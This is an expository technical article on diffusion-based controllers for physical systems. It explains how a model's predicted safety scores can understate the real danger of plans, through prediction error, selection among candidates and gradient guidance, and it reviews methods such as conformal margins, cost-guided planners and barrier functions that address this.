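# Generative control models: the gap between predicted and actual safety scores

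## Controllers that predict their own safety

A controller acts on a physical system to bring it to a desired state, for example by setting the heaters of a furnace, the magnets around a plasma or the forces on a fluid. Engineers usually derive these actions from equations or search for them in a simulator. A generative control model is a newer kind of controller, a neural network that learns from recorded examples and generates a whole sequence of actions by random sampling, often along with the states it predicts those actions will cause. An operator can check the predicted states against a safety rule before carrying out the actions, but the check is useful only if the predictions are accurate.

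To state the problem exactly, write $u$ for the state trajectory (the state of the system at every place and moment over a fixed period) and $w$ for the control sequence over the same period. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertain to Safe*, pose safe control as

$$w^* = \arg\min_w J(u,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(u,w)=0, \quad s(u)\le s_0.$$

The objective $J$ is a quantity to minimize, such as the distance between the final state and a target. The condition $C(u,w)=0$ represents the physics, and a trajectory $u$ satisfies it only if the system would actually move that way under the controls $w$. The safety score $s(u)$ is a single number computed from the trajectory. Higher scores mean more danger, and the safety limit $s_0$ is the highest score that still counts as safe.

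The safety score is defined differently for each system. In a task about smoke in a two-dimensional fluid, Hu and colleagues use the share of the smoke that enters a forbidden region, with a limit of 0.1. In a task about a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields, low values of a plasma quantity written $q_{95}$ are dangerous. They therefore use the negative of its lowest value, so that a higher score still means more danger. The limit of −4.98 means that $q_{95}$ must never fall below 4.98.

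### How a diffusion model makes a plan

Simulating the physics takes the most computation in this problem. Even for a one-dimensional fluid model, about the simplest case in this literature, the numerical solver that generates the training data takes 10,000 time steps per trajectory. A diffusion model replaces the solver with a learned approximation.

The technique comes from image generation. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a training example $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

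$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $k$ rises, so almost nothing of the example remains at the last step. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy version and the step number, and training adjusts it to predict the added noise by minimizing the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\|^2$. Sampling produces a new example that resembles the training data. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 such steps.

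The method is not limited to images. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model on trajectories. Each trajectory is a table with one column per time step, and each column contains the state and action for that step. The model removes noise from all columns at once, so an early action can depend on a later state, which planning towards a goal requires.

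*DiffPhyCon* (Wei, Hu et al., 2024) applies the idea to physical systems such as fluids. It joins the states $u$ and controls $w$ into one variable $z=[u,w]$ and trains a model on pairs of controls and the states they produced (90,000 trajectories for the one-dimensional fluid). The model learns the joint distribution $p(u,w)\propto \exp(-E_\theta(u,w))$, where the "energy" $E_\theta$ is low for pairs that look like the data. To control the system, the method searches for a pair that minimises $E_\theta(u,w)+\lambda J(u,w)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the objective $J$.

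The search happens inside the sampling, through guidance: a change to the denoising steps that makes the outputs score better on a chosen objective. Each step becomes

$$z_{k-1} = z_k - \eta\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_k,k) + \lambda\nabla J(\hat z_k)\right) + \xi,$$

with $\eta$ the step size and $\xi$ the fresh noise. The first term in the bracket moves the sample towards plausible pairs, and the second towards a better objective. Wei and colleagues evaluate $J$ on $\hat z_k$, the current estimate of the noise-free plan, because the noise in $z_k$ itself would distort the value. A penalty for scores above the safety limit can enter the bracket in the same way. Where a requirement has the form "the final state must equal this target", the designer can also feed the target to the network as a fixed input, which is known as conditioning. For the one-dimensional fluid, Wei and colleagues condition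 on the target and use guidance only to keep the control energy low.

The original problem strictly required $C(u,w)=0$, whereas a low $E_\theta$ means only that the pair resembles pairs from the data, which is a matter of degree. The same denoising run produces both the sampled controls and the sampled states, without using a law of motion to compute the states from the controls. The states may therefore be slightly or badly wrong for those controls.

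### Predicted score, actual score and the gap

So one control sequence has two trajectories. Let $\hat u$ be the one that the model expects and $u$ the one that follows when the system executes $w$. The predicted score is $s(\hat u)$, the actual score is $s(u)$, and the gap is

$$g = s(u) - s(\hat u).$$

A positive gap means that the model was too optimistic. A false-safe plan is one with

$$s(\hat u) \le s_0 < s(u),$$

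that is, a plan that passes the check and then breaks the limit.

One can obtain $\hat u$ from the same sampling run as the controls, as above, or fix the controls first and sample only the states. Hu and colleagues do the second by writing the clean control sequence into the network's input at every denoising step, so that only the states start as noise. They need this version to measure the model's error on recorded cases, where the controls and the true outcome are both known.

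The "actual" safety scores in these papers are computed from trajectories produced by a reference simulator. Wei and colleagues state that, although their model also generates states, they always compute the reported control error by feeding the controls into the numerical solver. Hu and colleagues do the same for that system. This keeps the model's overly favorable predictions out of the published results, but only the predicted $\hat u$ is available when the controller chooses its actions. In the tokamak task, the reference simulator is itself a neural network trained on five years of records from the KSTAR tokamak, so the "actual" score there is computed from the output of a second learned model.

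A positive gap is the dangerous kind because a plan with a zero or negative gap cannot be false-safe. By definition, a plan is false-safe exactly when $s(\hat u)\le s_0$ and $g > s_0 - s(\hat u)$. The predicted headroom, $s_0 - s(\hat u)$, is never negative for a plan that passes the check, so $g$ must be positive to exceed it. A positive gap within the headroom does not make the plan false-safe.

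A negative gap costs performance. Suppose for a moment that the gap had the same value $g$ for every plan. Comparing the predicted score with $s_0$ would then amount to comparing the actual score with $s_0+g$. A positive $g$ loosens the limit without anyone having decided to loosen it; a negative $g$ tightens it, and the controller discards plans that would have been safe and might have served the objective better. (A constant gap would be easy to correct, by subtraction. Real gaps differ from plan to plan.)

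A tighter safety limit can greatly reduce performance, because the two goals often conflict. In the smoke task, a network that imitated recorded controls delivered about 71% of the smoke to its target but broke the safety limit in 88% of cases. When Hu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the safe recordings alone, violations fell to 8% of cases, and the smoke delivered fell to about 25%. That caution came from the choice of data rather than from a pessimistic prediction, but an operator whose model overstates every danger also loses performance.

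### An example on the Burgers equation

The one-dimensional fluid model mentioned above is the Burgers equation:

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx} + w.$$

Here $u(t,x)$ is the flow at time $t$ and at point $x$ on a line from 0 to 1, and the subscripts mark rates of change in time and along the line. The term $u\,u_x$ lets the flow carry itself along, so that fast stretches catch up with slow ones and fronts steepen. The term $\nu\,u_{xx}$ is viscosity, which smooths the fronts out again ($\nu=0.01$ in the experiments of Hu and colleagues), and $w$ is the outside force that the controller chooses. The objective is the squared distance between the final state and a target state. The safety score is the largest squared value that the state reaches anywhere at any time,

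$$s(u)=\sup_{t,x} u(t,x)^2,$$

and the limit is 0.64, so the flow may never exceed 0.8 in either direction. In all 50 test cases, the recorded trajectory that supplies the target breaks this limit. The controller has to find a tamer route to the same end.

In a hypothetical example, the model predicts a score of 0.60 for a plan, which corresponds to a peak flow of about 0.775. The plan passes because the predicted score is 0.04 below the limit. The solver then calculates an actual score of 0.68, which corresponds to a peak flow of about 0.825. The gap of 0.08 is twice the predicted headroom, so the plan is false-safe, meaning it passed but exceeds the limit.

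The predicted peak was off by only 0.05, which squaring turned into a gap of 0.08 (near the limit, the gap is about 1.6 times the error in the peak). Wei and colleagues store a Burgers trajectory as 11 snapshots of 128 points, or 1,408 values. The score depends only on the largest, so a model could get 1,407 of them right and still produce a false-safe plan. One wrong value would barely change the average prediction error or the objective, which depends only on the final state. A run that overshoots halfway can still hit its target perfectly.

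An error of the same size can have different consequences, as in two more invented examples. A plan predicted at 0.50 that comes out at 0.58 also has a gap of 0.08, but it is safe. A plan predicted at 0.68 that would have come out at 0.60 has a gap of −0.08. The controller refuses it and has to choose another plan, perhaps one with a worse final state.

### Where the concern was stated

In a paper presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hu and colleagues warn that uncertainty in the model's predictions may cause "a gap between the actual and predicted safety scores" and lead to unsafe events that the model did not predict. Their system, SafeDiffCon, adds a margin to the predicted score. It calculates this margin from past errors using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

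The same eleven researchers had proposed a precursor, SafeConPhy, a few months earlier in *A Probabilistic Generative Method for Safe Physical System Control Problems* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2024), a poster at the NeurIPS workshop Safe Generative AI. SafeConPhy covered the Burgers and smoke tasks, and the later paper added the tokamak. DiffPhyCon, which most of the same people had worked on, had no safety constraint.

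Distrust of learned models predates all of this work. Janner and colleagues remarked in 2022 that powerful optimisers exploit a learned model's errors, so the resulting plans look more like adversarial examples (inputs that fool a network) than good trajectories. Hu and colleagues narrow this concern to one number with a limit on it, so designers can measure the error and allow for it.

### Three claims about a plan

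"This plan is safe" can mean at least three things, and the literature on generative control slides between them.

Calling a plan safe can mean that it is safe according to the model, $s(\hat u)\le s_0$. Anyone with the model can check this instantly by computing the score from the model's own output. The invented Burgers plan met this condition. But we can't conclude anything about the real system's safety from this condition without a bound on the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

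A safety claim can mean that the plan is safe with a stated probability, $P(s(u)\le s_0)\ge 1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of failure. To support this claim, the controller needs a margin $q$ that the gap exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$, and it must execute a plan only if $s(\hat u)+q\le s_0$. The invented plan has a predicted score of 0.60 and a limit of 0.64, so a margin of 0.10 would have stopped it and a margin of 0.03 would not. The probability applies to the procedure over many cases, under assumptions about how those cases arise. With $\alpha=0.05$, up to one in twenty proposed plans may pass the check and still break the limit. If the controller refuses most proposals, the failure rate among the plans it executes can be higher.

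By the central theorem of Hu and colleagues, the actual score falls within $q$ of the predicted score with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This does not by itself guarantee that a plan is safe. The interval from 0.50 to 0.70 contains the actual score of 0.68, but the plan is unsafe. The theorem guarantees safety with that probability only when the upper end of the interval is also within the limit. The slides for *From Uncertain to Safe* explicitly state the aim of keeping the whole interval, and not only the prediction, inside the safe range.

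Finally, the sentence can mean literally that $s(u)\le s_0$ for this plan when the system executes it. An observer can establish that after the run. Establishing it beforehand requires an exact simulator or a proof that covers every way the system might respond. Hu and colleagues made observations of this kind in simulators, on a finite set of cases, and report that none of SafeDiffCon's test trajectories were unsafe.

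The wording around the two papers shows how easily a probabilistic safety claim can be mistaken for an absolute one. The workshop paper's abstract describes the output as "certified as safe with a user-defined probability". The lay summary of *From Uncertain to Safe* on the conference website describes the method with the phrase "ensure safe and effective control". Someone who read only the summary would expect every plan to be safe, but even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem allows a share $\alpha$ of misses.

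## Why the predicted score errs on the unsafe side

The predicted score can err on the unsafe side even if the model overrates danger as often as it underrates it. The controller executes only the plans it selects, and it selects them by their predicted safety, so it executes plans whose danger the model underrates more often than plans whose danger it overrates. The size of this effect depends on the size of the model's errors, which have several sources.

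### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Some systems respond differently to the same controls, for example because the wind shifts or a valve sticks. This randomness, called aleatoric uncertainty, prevents any model from predicting the actual score exactly, even with more data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. The Burgers equation has no randomness because the starting state and the outside force determine the whole flow, so any gap between the predicted and actual scores comes from the model.

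A diffusion model adds its own randomness by sampling the states, so two runs with the same controls can give different predicted scores. Occasionally a run produces a physically impossible trajectory. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) compares such trajectories to the artifacts of image generators.

Averaging many samples removes this noise but can hide danger. Suppose, to invent a case, that the flow peaks at 0.9 at one of two points, with equal probability, and stays at 0.3 at the other. The average trajectory has 0.6 at both points and a score of 0.36, well inside the limit of 0.64. Every real outcome scores 0.81. For any score that is a convex function of the trajectory, as the Burgers score is,

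$$s(\mathbb{E}[u]) \le \mathbb{E}[s(u)],$$

so a model that blurs several possible outcomes into one predicts too little danger before any selection takes place. A network that learns to predict states by minimising squared error tends towards exactly such an average. Diffusion models are less prone to it because each sample represents one outcome.

Errors from lack of knowledge are harder to spot because they vary with the plan. A model can predict familiar actions well and be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones, and nothing in its output distinguishes the two cases. (A model that works from camera images can also lose the decisive detail when it compresses them.) *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot controller that searches for corrective actions in a learned world model. It warns that implausible actions take the model outside its training data, where it makes errors that the search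 can exploit. The controller therefore samples candidates near the action that the robot's existing policy proposes, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Errors that accumulate over the horizon

Many world models predict one step at a time and take each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose that every step adds an error of at most $\delta$, and that the learned step function enlarges an existing error by a factor of at most $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

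$$\delta\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}).$$

With $L=1$ the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, so fifteen steps give $15\delta$. With $L=1.1$ they give about $32\delta$.

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) measured this kind of decay in a driving simulator. A small network read a task-relevant signal from the world model's internal state, first from states based on real observations and then from imagined ones. Over 15 imagined steps, the separation between the network's outputs fell by 57%. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a positive case above a negative one, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The planner avoided nothing unless it received privileged information. The study used a single training seed, so the figures may not carry over to other runs.

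Lee and Choi say diffusion planners accumulate less error because they denoise the whole trajectory at once. The problem returns when a planner builds a long route from short pieces. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) shows a nine-segment plan for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The plan starts and ends where it should, but its second segment passes through walls.

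### States that the controls would not produce

A joint diffusion model generates states and actions together, with no law of motion tying them to each other, and *DDAT* (2025) criticises the planner by Janner and colleagues on this ground. If a model generates only the actions and the system determines the states, the states are feasible by definition, but the plans get worse because action sequences are jagged and harder to predict than states. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026), on the search for hidden targets, uses the term "optimism bias" for a fault in planners that generate states and actions together.

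Guidance can widen the mismatch. Many planners train a separate network to estimate the return $J$ (the quantity to maximise) of the finished plan from a noisy version $\tau_k$, then follow the network's gradient. With a squared-error loss, the network learns $\mathbb{E}[J\mid\tau_k]$, but correct guidance requires the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{J}\mid\tau_k]$. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans the two gradients differ by at least a constant times $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the plan. This error pushes the sample away from the data manifold, the thin region of trajectory space that the recorded examples occupy.

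A safety penalty can do the same even when its gradient is exact. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, consider a noisy plan at distance $D$ from the data manifold. Let $F$ be the outward part of the push from the safety penalty, $C$ an upper bound on the denoiser's pull, and $R$ a bound on a curvature term. If

$$D\,(F-C) > \tfrac12 R,$$

then a sufficiently small denoising step increases the expected squared distance from the manifold. The authors call this manifold rupture: the plan satisfies the safety constraint, but the robot cannot follow it.

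Yang and colleagues tested their planning method in a simulated maze with one unsafe region near a narrow corner, over 100 episodes with random starts and goals. SafeDiffuser, a baseline that corrects the path during denoising, generated paths that cleared the region by a margin of 0.010, while two planners without safety handling generated paths that reached about 0.9 inside it. In execution, however, the baselines, including SafeDiffuser, reached the goal without a collision in only 40–50% of episodes. The proposed method, which first chooses a route through a graph of recorded states and uses diffusion only for the short stretches between them, did so in 98%.

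### How selection makes unbiased errors optimistic

Suppose that every candidate plan has an actual score of 0.70, above the limit of 0.64. The prediction errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, so the model is unbiased. A candidate passes by mistake if its error is −0.06 or lower, which is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The probability is

$$\Phi(-1.2)\approx 0.115,$$

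where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the controller samples 20 candidates with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.115)^{20}\approx 0.91.$$

| Candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Average of the lowest predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 0.700 |
| 5 | 46% | 0.642 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.607 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.575 |

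With 20 candidates, the plan with the lowest predicted score has an average gap of 0.093, although the average gap over all candidates is zero. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. More computation makes it worse here, because each additional candidate is another chance for a predicted score to be too low.

The example is pessimistic in two ways. First, it treats the candidates' errors as independent, but candidates from one model usually share some of their errors. If they shared them completely, the chance of a mistaken pass would stay at 11.5% for any number of candidates. Second, the example includes no safe plan. If one candidate had an actual score of 0.50, a controller that took the lowest prediction would usually choose it. But a controller normally takes the plan with the best objective value among those that pass. Where safety and performance conflict, unsafe plans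 tend to have better objective values, so the controller can choose one unsafe plan that passed by mistake over nineteen safe ones. The discussion of margins covers statistical corrections for this selection.

*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure in planners that generate many trajectories and execute the one with the highest predicted value. In a stress test with 500 candidates in a maze, some of the selected trajectories passed through walls. The paper's remedy, SAGE, uses a second learned model to check the first ten steps of each candidate. This model predicts the next state from the planned action, and a large difference between the predicted and planned states suggests that the action would not produce the planned state. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions in a short stretch of a real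 recording, this difference identified the corrupted steps with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99.

SAGE discards the 20% of candidates with the largest mismatch and penalises the rest in proportion to their mismatch. Over 18 simulated tasks, the average normalised score rose from 95.59 to 97.69. On one kitchen task the score rose from 90.0 to 96.6, while the average gain on the three maze tasks was within statistical noise. These scores measure task performance, so they are only indirect evidence of how many infeasible plans the filter removed.

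Generating better candidate plans does not necessarily lead to a better chosen plan. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) compared two plan generators under the same selection rule. With the stronger generator, the quality of the best available candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the quality of the chosen one fell slightly, from 89.82 to 89.64. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate therefore more than tripled, from 0.51 to 1.72.

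### Why gradients find errors faster

Random sampling has to wait for a lucky error. Guidance can move towards one. Since the predicted score equals the actual score minus the gap, a step that lowers the predicted score follows

$$-\nabla_w s(\hat u) = -\nabla_w s(u) + \nabla_w g.$$

The first term on the right makes the plan safer, while the second raises the predicted score relative to the plan's actual safety. The controller can compute only their sum, so it cannot distinguish between the two effects.

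With $d$ control values, a small step in a random direction typically changes the gap by $1/\sqrt d$ times as much as a step of the same length along $\nabla_w g$. In the smoke task of Hu and colleagues, the controller sets 1,792 spatial values, so a gradient step typically changes the gap about 42 times as much as a random one. That is an upper limit, because guidance follows both terms and the denoiser pulls the sample back towards the data.

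Researchers call the result model exploitation. In the account given by *RENEW* (2026), a policy (a rule for choosing actions) finds transitions that the model misestimates and earns high returns from them that do not transfer to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it through a pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Let $J$ be the true expected return and $\hat J$ the return according to the model. The model is exploitable if such a pair exists with

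$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that if the set of policies includes all those that can change over time, a model that fails to distinguish some policies must also rank at least one pair in the wrong order. The only exceptions are trivial cases where every policy has the same return. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions. Experiments are needed to measure how often a planner finds a reversed pair and how much it loses as a result. For a weaker definition that tolerates small reversals, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to avoid exploitation.

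### Where recorded data run out

Controllers with no safety guarantee are usually not allowed to experiment on the real system, so they learn from recordings. Hu and colleagues note that the distance between those recordings and the safe, high-performing region makes prediction errors worse. In their smoke data, 53.1% of the recordings break the safety limit, and the average safety score is 0.3215, more than three times the limit. In their tokamak data, 71.18% are unsafe. Recordings that are both safe and high-performing are rarer than safe ones, so optimisation moves the plan towards a region where the model had few examples to learn from. When Hu and colleagues removed the margin from SafeDiffCon, it produced unsafe trajectories.

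The problem is older than diffusion planning. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on a fixed set of recordings, and many of its methods penalise or forbid actions that are rare in those recordings. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, pointed out that checking one step at a time does not look far enough ahead. An action that is common in the data can still lead to a state from which every continuation is rare, much as a drone can fly straight until it is too close to a tree to turn.

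Kang's answer, the Lyapunov density model, assigns each state $x$ and action $a$ a value $G(x,a)$. It starts at $-\log P(x,a)$, where $P$ is the density of the recorded data, and the following update repeats until the values stop changing:

$$G(x,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(x,a),\ \min_{a'} G(f(x,a),a')\right\}.$$

Here $f(x,a)$ is the next state. Suppose an action has density 0.2 but every continuation passes through a region with density 0.01 or less. With a cutoff of 0.05, a one-step check accepts the action. The Lyapunov density model gives it a value of at least $-\log 0.01$ and rules it out.

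The controller's behavior depends heavily on the cutoff. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a low cutoff allowed so much model exploitation that the robot fell over, a high one left it standing still, and one in between let it hop to its target. In practice $G$ also has to be learned from the same recordings, so it too can be wrong where they are sparse. Kang reports that a weaker form of the guarantee still holds despite such errors. Staying close to the data makes the predictions more reliable but does not by itself make the controller safe. In the smoke task, a controller could stay very close to the recordings and still break the limit more than half the time.

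### Measurements of model exploitation

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest recent measurement in *CriticJEPA*. They used a fixed world model for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and measured the robot's final distance from its subgoal, as a squared distance in the model's compressed representation of camera images. They reset the simulator to exactly the same state before executing each plan. They define "optimism" as the actual error minus the predicted error, so it has the same sign as the gap.

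In one experiment, a gradient planner ran for 90 steps from 720 saved states. The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 22.8 after 30, but rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the same world model but changed the source of the plans. At each of 300 states, they executed eight candidates from gradient search, eight recorded action sequences that began in similar states, and eight samples from a flow model. They had trained the flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model, to propose actions for a given goal.

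| Source of candidates | Mean optimism | Rank correlation of predicted and actual error | Model picks the best of eight | Actual error of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 17.4 | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 1.9 | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Flow model | 1.2 | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model's ranking of the search results was no better than picking at random, which would find the best candidate 12.5% of the time. It ranked recorded actions best, but those were not chosen for the current goal and ended far from it. Each gradient-search candidate was also selected as the best of 100 starting points, so the figure of 17.4 combines the effects of selection and the gradient. None of these numbers is a safety score, but the search did sometimes plan impossible subgoals. In failed runs, 2.34% of the planned subgoals lay inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful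 runs.

In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) traced exploitation to one world model's prediction that the cube would attach to the arm after grasps that missed it. The researchers collected the planner's failures, retrained the world model on them, and then retrained the planner. On the harder goals, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. Much of the error therefore came from missing data. But this fix requires executing the failures first, which a safety-critical system has to avoid.

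Other experiments found little or no additional exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated balancing task, using three seeds with ten episodes each. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step may explain this.

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested a gradient-based planner that starts from a sampled plan and improves it in small, restricted steps. The task was to steer a simulated robot past hazards to a series of goals. With a horizon of ten steps, all planners overestimated their return by similar amounts (2.05 to 2.19), including samplers that drew 128 times as many candidates. Part of this overestimate comes from the training method, which favours high value estimates. With a horizon of 30 steps, the range was 2.41 to 2.56, though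 with a different world model. Liu and colleagues found that the first ten gradient steps help. Together, these results suggest that the distance from a plausible starting plan matters more than the use of gradients as such.

Younger's experiments show how far safety in the model can be from safety in the environment. On the easier of two tasks, with no margin around the hazards, 97% of the planner's steps ended with a plan that provably met the safety constraint in the model, but 57% of the 30 episodes ended in a violation. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so even a small error rate per step can lead to that many violations. With a margin of half a metre, violations fell to 7% of episodes, but the return dropped to about a third of its best value. Once the margin was at least 0.1 metres, false-safe plans became a minor cause of violations. Between 93% and 98% of the remaining violations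 followed a plan that the model had already marked as unsafe, and the planner had no backup policy to switch to.

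## Safety constraints enforced on the generated plan

A designer can build a sampler so that every plan it outputs satisfies the safety limit. This controls the predicted score, which is easier to control than the actual score. Suppose the Burgers model outputs a plan with a peak flow of 0.9, and a program then caps every predicted value at 0.8. The predicted score falls from 0.81 to 0.64, and the plan passes the safety check. But the cap doesn't change the controls, so the actual score stays the same. If the original prediction was right, the cap has turned a plan that the check would have rejected into a false-safe one.

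Published methods are less crude, and most also change the controls. Whether the new controls lower the actual score too depends on how the real system responds to them.

### A cost term in the guidance

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, propose a planner called TREBI, which builds on the diffusion planner of Janner and colleagues. Its safety score is the total cost $C(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, and its safety limit is a budget that the user can change at run time. With $R$ as the reward to maximise and $z$ as the remaining budget, each denoising step moves the plan along

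$$g=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\nabla R(\tau) & \text{if } C(\tau)\le z,\\ \lambda\,(\nabla R(\tau)-n\,\nabla C(\tau)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $n$ sets the strength of the penalty. The controller executes the first action, observes the real cost $c$, and plans again with a budget of $(z-c)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If the real cost is higher than predicted, later plans must meet a tighter budget, but this does not undo the cost already incurred.

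The paper bounds the real cost of a planned trajectory. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C(\tau)\le s_0+\sum_{t=0}^{L}\frac{\gamma^t k_\delta}{\sqrt{N(x_t,a_t)}},$$

where $N(x_t,a_t)$ counts how often the recordings contain that state and action, and $k_\delta$ is a constant. To invent an example, take $k_\delta=1$, no discounting and 100 steps. If the recordings contain every pair 100 times, the real cost can exceed the budget by 10. If they contain every pair once, it can exceed it by 100.

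The proof in the appendix shows that this bound covers only part of the gap. It compares the real cost function with the estimated one along the same trajectory, so it bounds the error in the estimated cost of a given sequence of states and actions. It leaves out the error that arises when the system moves through states other than the planned ones, although the same lemma's bound on the reward does include terms for wrong dynamics. The planned and actual trajectories coincide if the system is deterministic and the model has learned its transitions exactly, but assuming this removes most of the problem. In a continuous system, almost no state recurs exactly, so the counts mean little unless someone groups similar states.

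The bound also applies to an ideal sampler that never produces a plan above the budget. TREBI approaches that ideal only as $n$ goes to infinity, and in a pendulum test, setting $n$ to 10,000 worsened both reward and constraint satisfaction.

Lin and colleagues measured actual outcomes on a live advertising platform, where TREBI placed bids for ten days for advertisers who had each set a minimum return on their spending. It missed that minimum in 14.69% of trajectories, compared with 18.66% to 22.94% for four other methods.

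### A cost target as an input

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the cost an input to the model. As *CORMA* (2026) describes the method, a sequence model receives the recent states and actions, along with the reward and cost still to come at each step. In training, these two totals come from the rest of the recording, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded action. In use, the operator enters a desired reward and a cost budget, and the controller subtracts the actual reward and cost from them after every step. The operator can therefore change the budget without retraining the model.

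The policy outputs actions without a state trajectory, so there is no predicted score to check and no gap in the strict sense. It takes the cost budget as an input, but nothing forces it to stay within that budget. The model imitates recordings with a similar cost, so it has to extrapolate if the operator requests a high reward at a cost for which no recording achieved that reward. Exceeding the budget causes a similar problem. Where costs cannot be negative, the remaining cost in a recording is never below zero, but in use, subtracting the costs incurred so far from the budget can give a negative number. The controller then has to act on an input that was absent from training, just when it most needs to be careful. Hu and colleagues later used both this method and TREBI as baselines for SafeDiffCon.

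### Learning which states can still be kept safe

A state can be within the limit and already doomed, like a car that is still on the road but too fast for the next bend. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the danger of a single state, and suppose that the safety score of a trajectory is its highest $\sigma$, as in the Burgers task. The lowest score that any controller could achieve from state $x$ then satisfies

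$$V(x)=\max\left\{\sigma(x),\ \min_a V(f(x,a))\right\},$$

where $f(x,a)$ is the next state. The feasible region contains the states with $V(x)\le s_0$. Kang's Lyapunov density model has the same structure, with the rarity of the data in place of danger.

FISOR, the method of *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), learns a version of $V$ from recordings before it trains a policy. The training weights errors in one direction nine times as heavily as errors in the other, which moves the estimate towards the value of the best recorded action without evaluating unrecorded actions. FISOR then learns the expected reward and trains a diffusion model to propose actions that increase reward inside the feasible region and reduce the violation outside it.

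Because $V$ is learned from recorded rather than generated transitions, it estimates an actual safety score. The network's estimate can still be wrong, and where it is too low, the policy optimizes for reward in states that no controller could keep safe.

### Barrier functions inside the denoising steps

Control theory has a way to keep a system inside a safe region one moment at a time. Let the system follow

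$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,w,$$

where $w$ is the control, $f$ is now the system's own drift and $g$ describes how the control acts. Let $b(x)=s_0-\sigma(x)$ be the headroom of a state, so that $b\ge 0$ means safe. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one permitted control with

$$\nabla b(x)^\top\left(f(x)+g(x)\,w\right)+\kappa(b(x))\ge 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The first term is the rate at which the headroom changes. If $b$ is the distance to a wall in metres and $\kappa(b)=2b$, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres it may approach at 0.2, and at the wall not at all. A controller that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition stays safe, provided that $f$ and $g$ are right.

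Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the condition to the movement of the plan during denoising. Their guarantee works as follows.

1. The denoiser proposes a change to each planned state $x_k$. Dividing the change by the step size gives a proposed velocity $\bar v_k$.
2. SafeDiffuser treats this velocity as a free choice, $\dot x_k=v_k$.
3. An optimiser finds the $v_k$ closest to $\bar v_k$ with $\nabla b(x_k)^\top v_k+\kappa(b(x_k))\ge 0$.
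4. With $\kappa(b)=\kappa b$, a state that starts unsafe has a violation that shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$ over the denoising time $t$. A state that has become safe stays safe.

In a Burgers plan with $b=0.64-u^2$, $\kappa=0.5$ and a step size of 1, a flow value of $u=1.0$ has headroom $b=-0.36$, so the condition requires $v\le -0.09$. If the denoiser proposes −0.02, the optimiser substitutes −0.09 and the flow value drops to 0.91. The next step must lower it to about 0.86, and later steps continue towards the boundary at 0.8. An exponential decay never reaches the boundary, so the proof relies on the sampler's random noise to carry the state across, "with almost probability 1".

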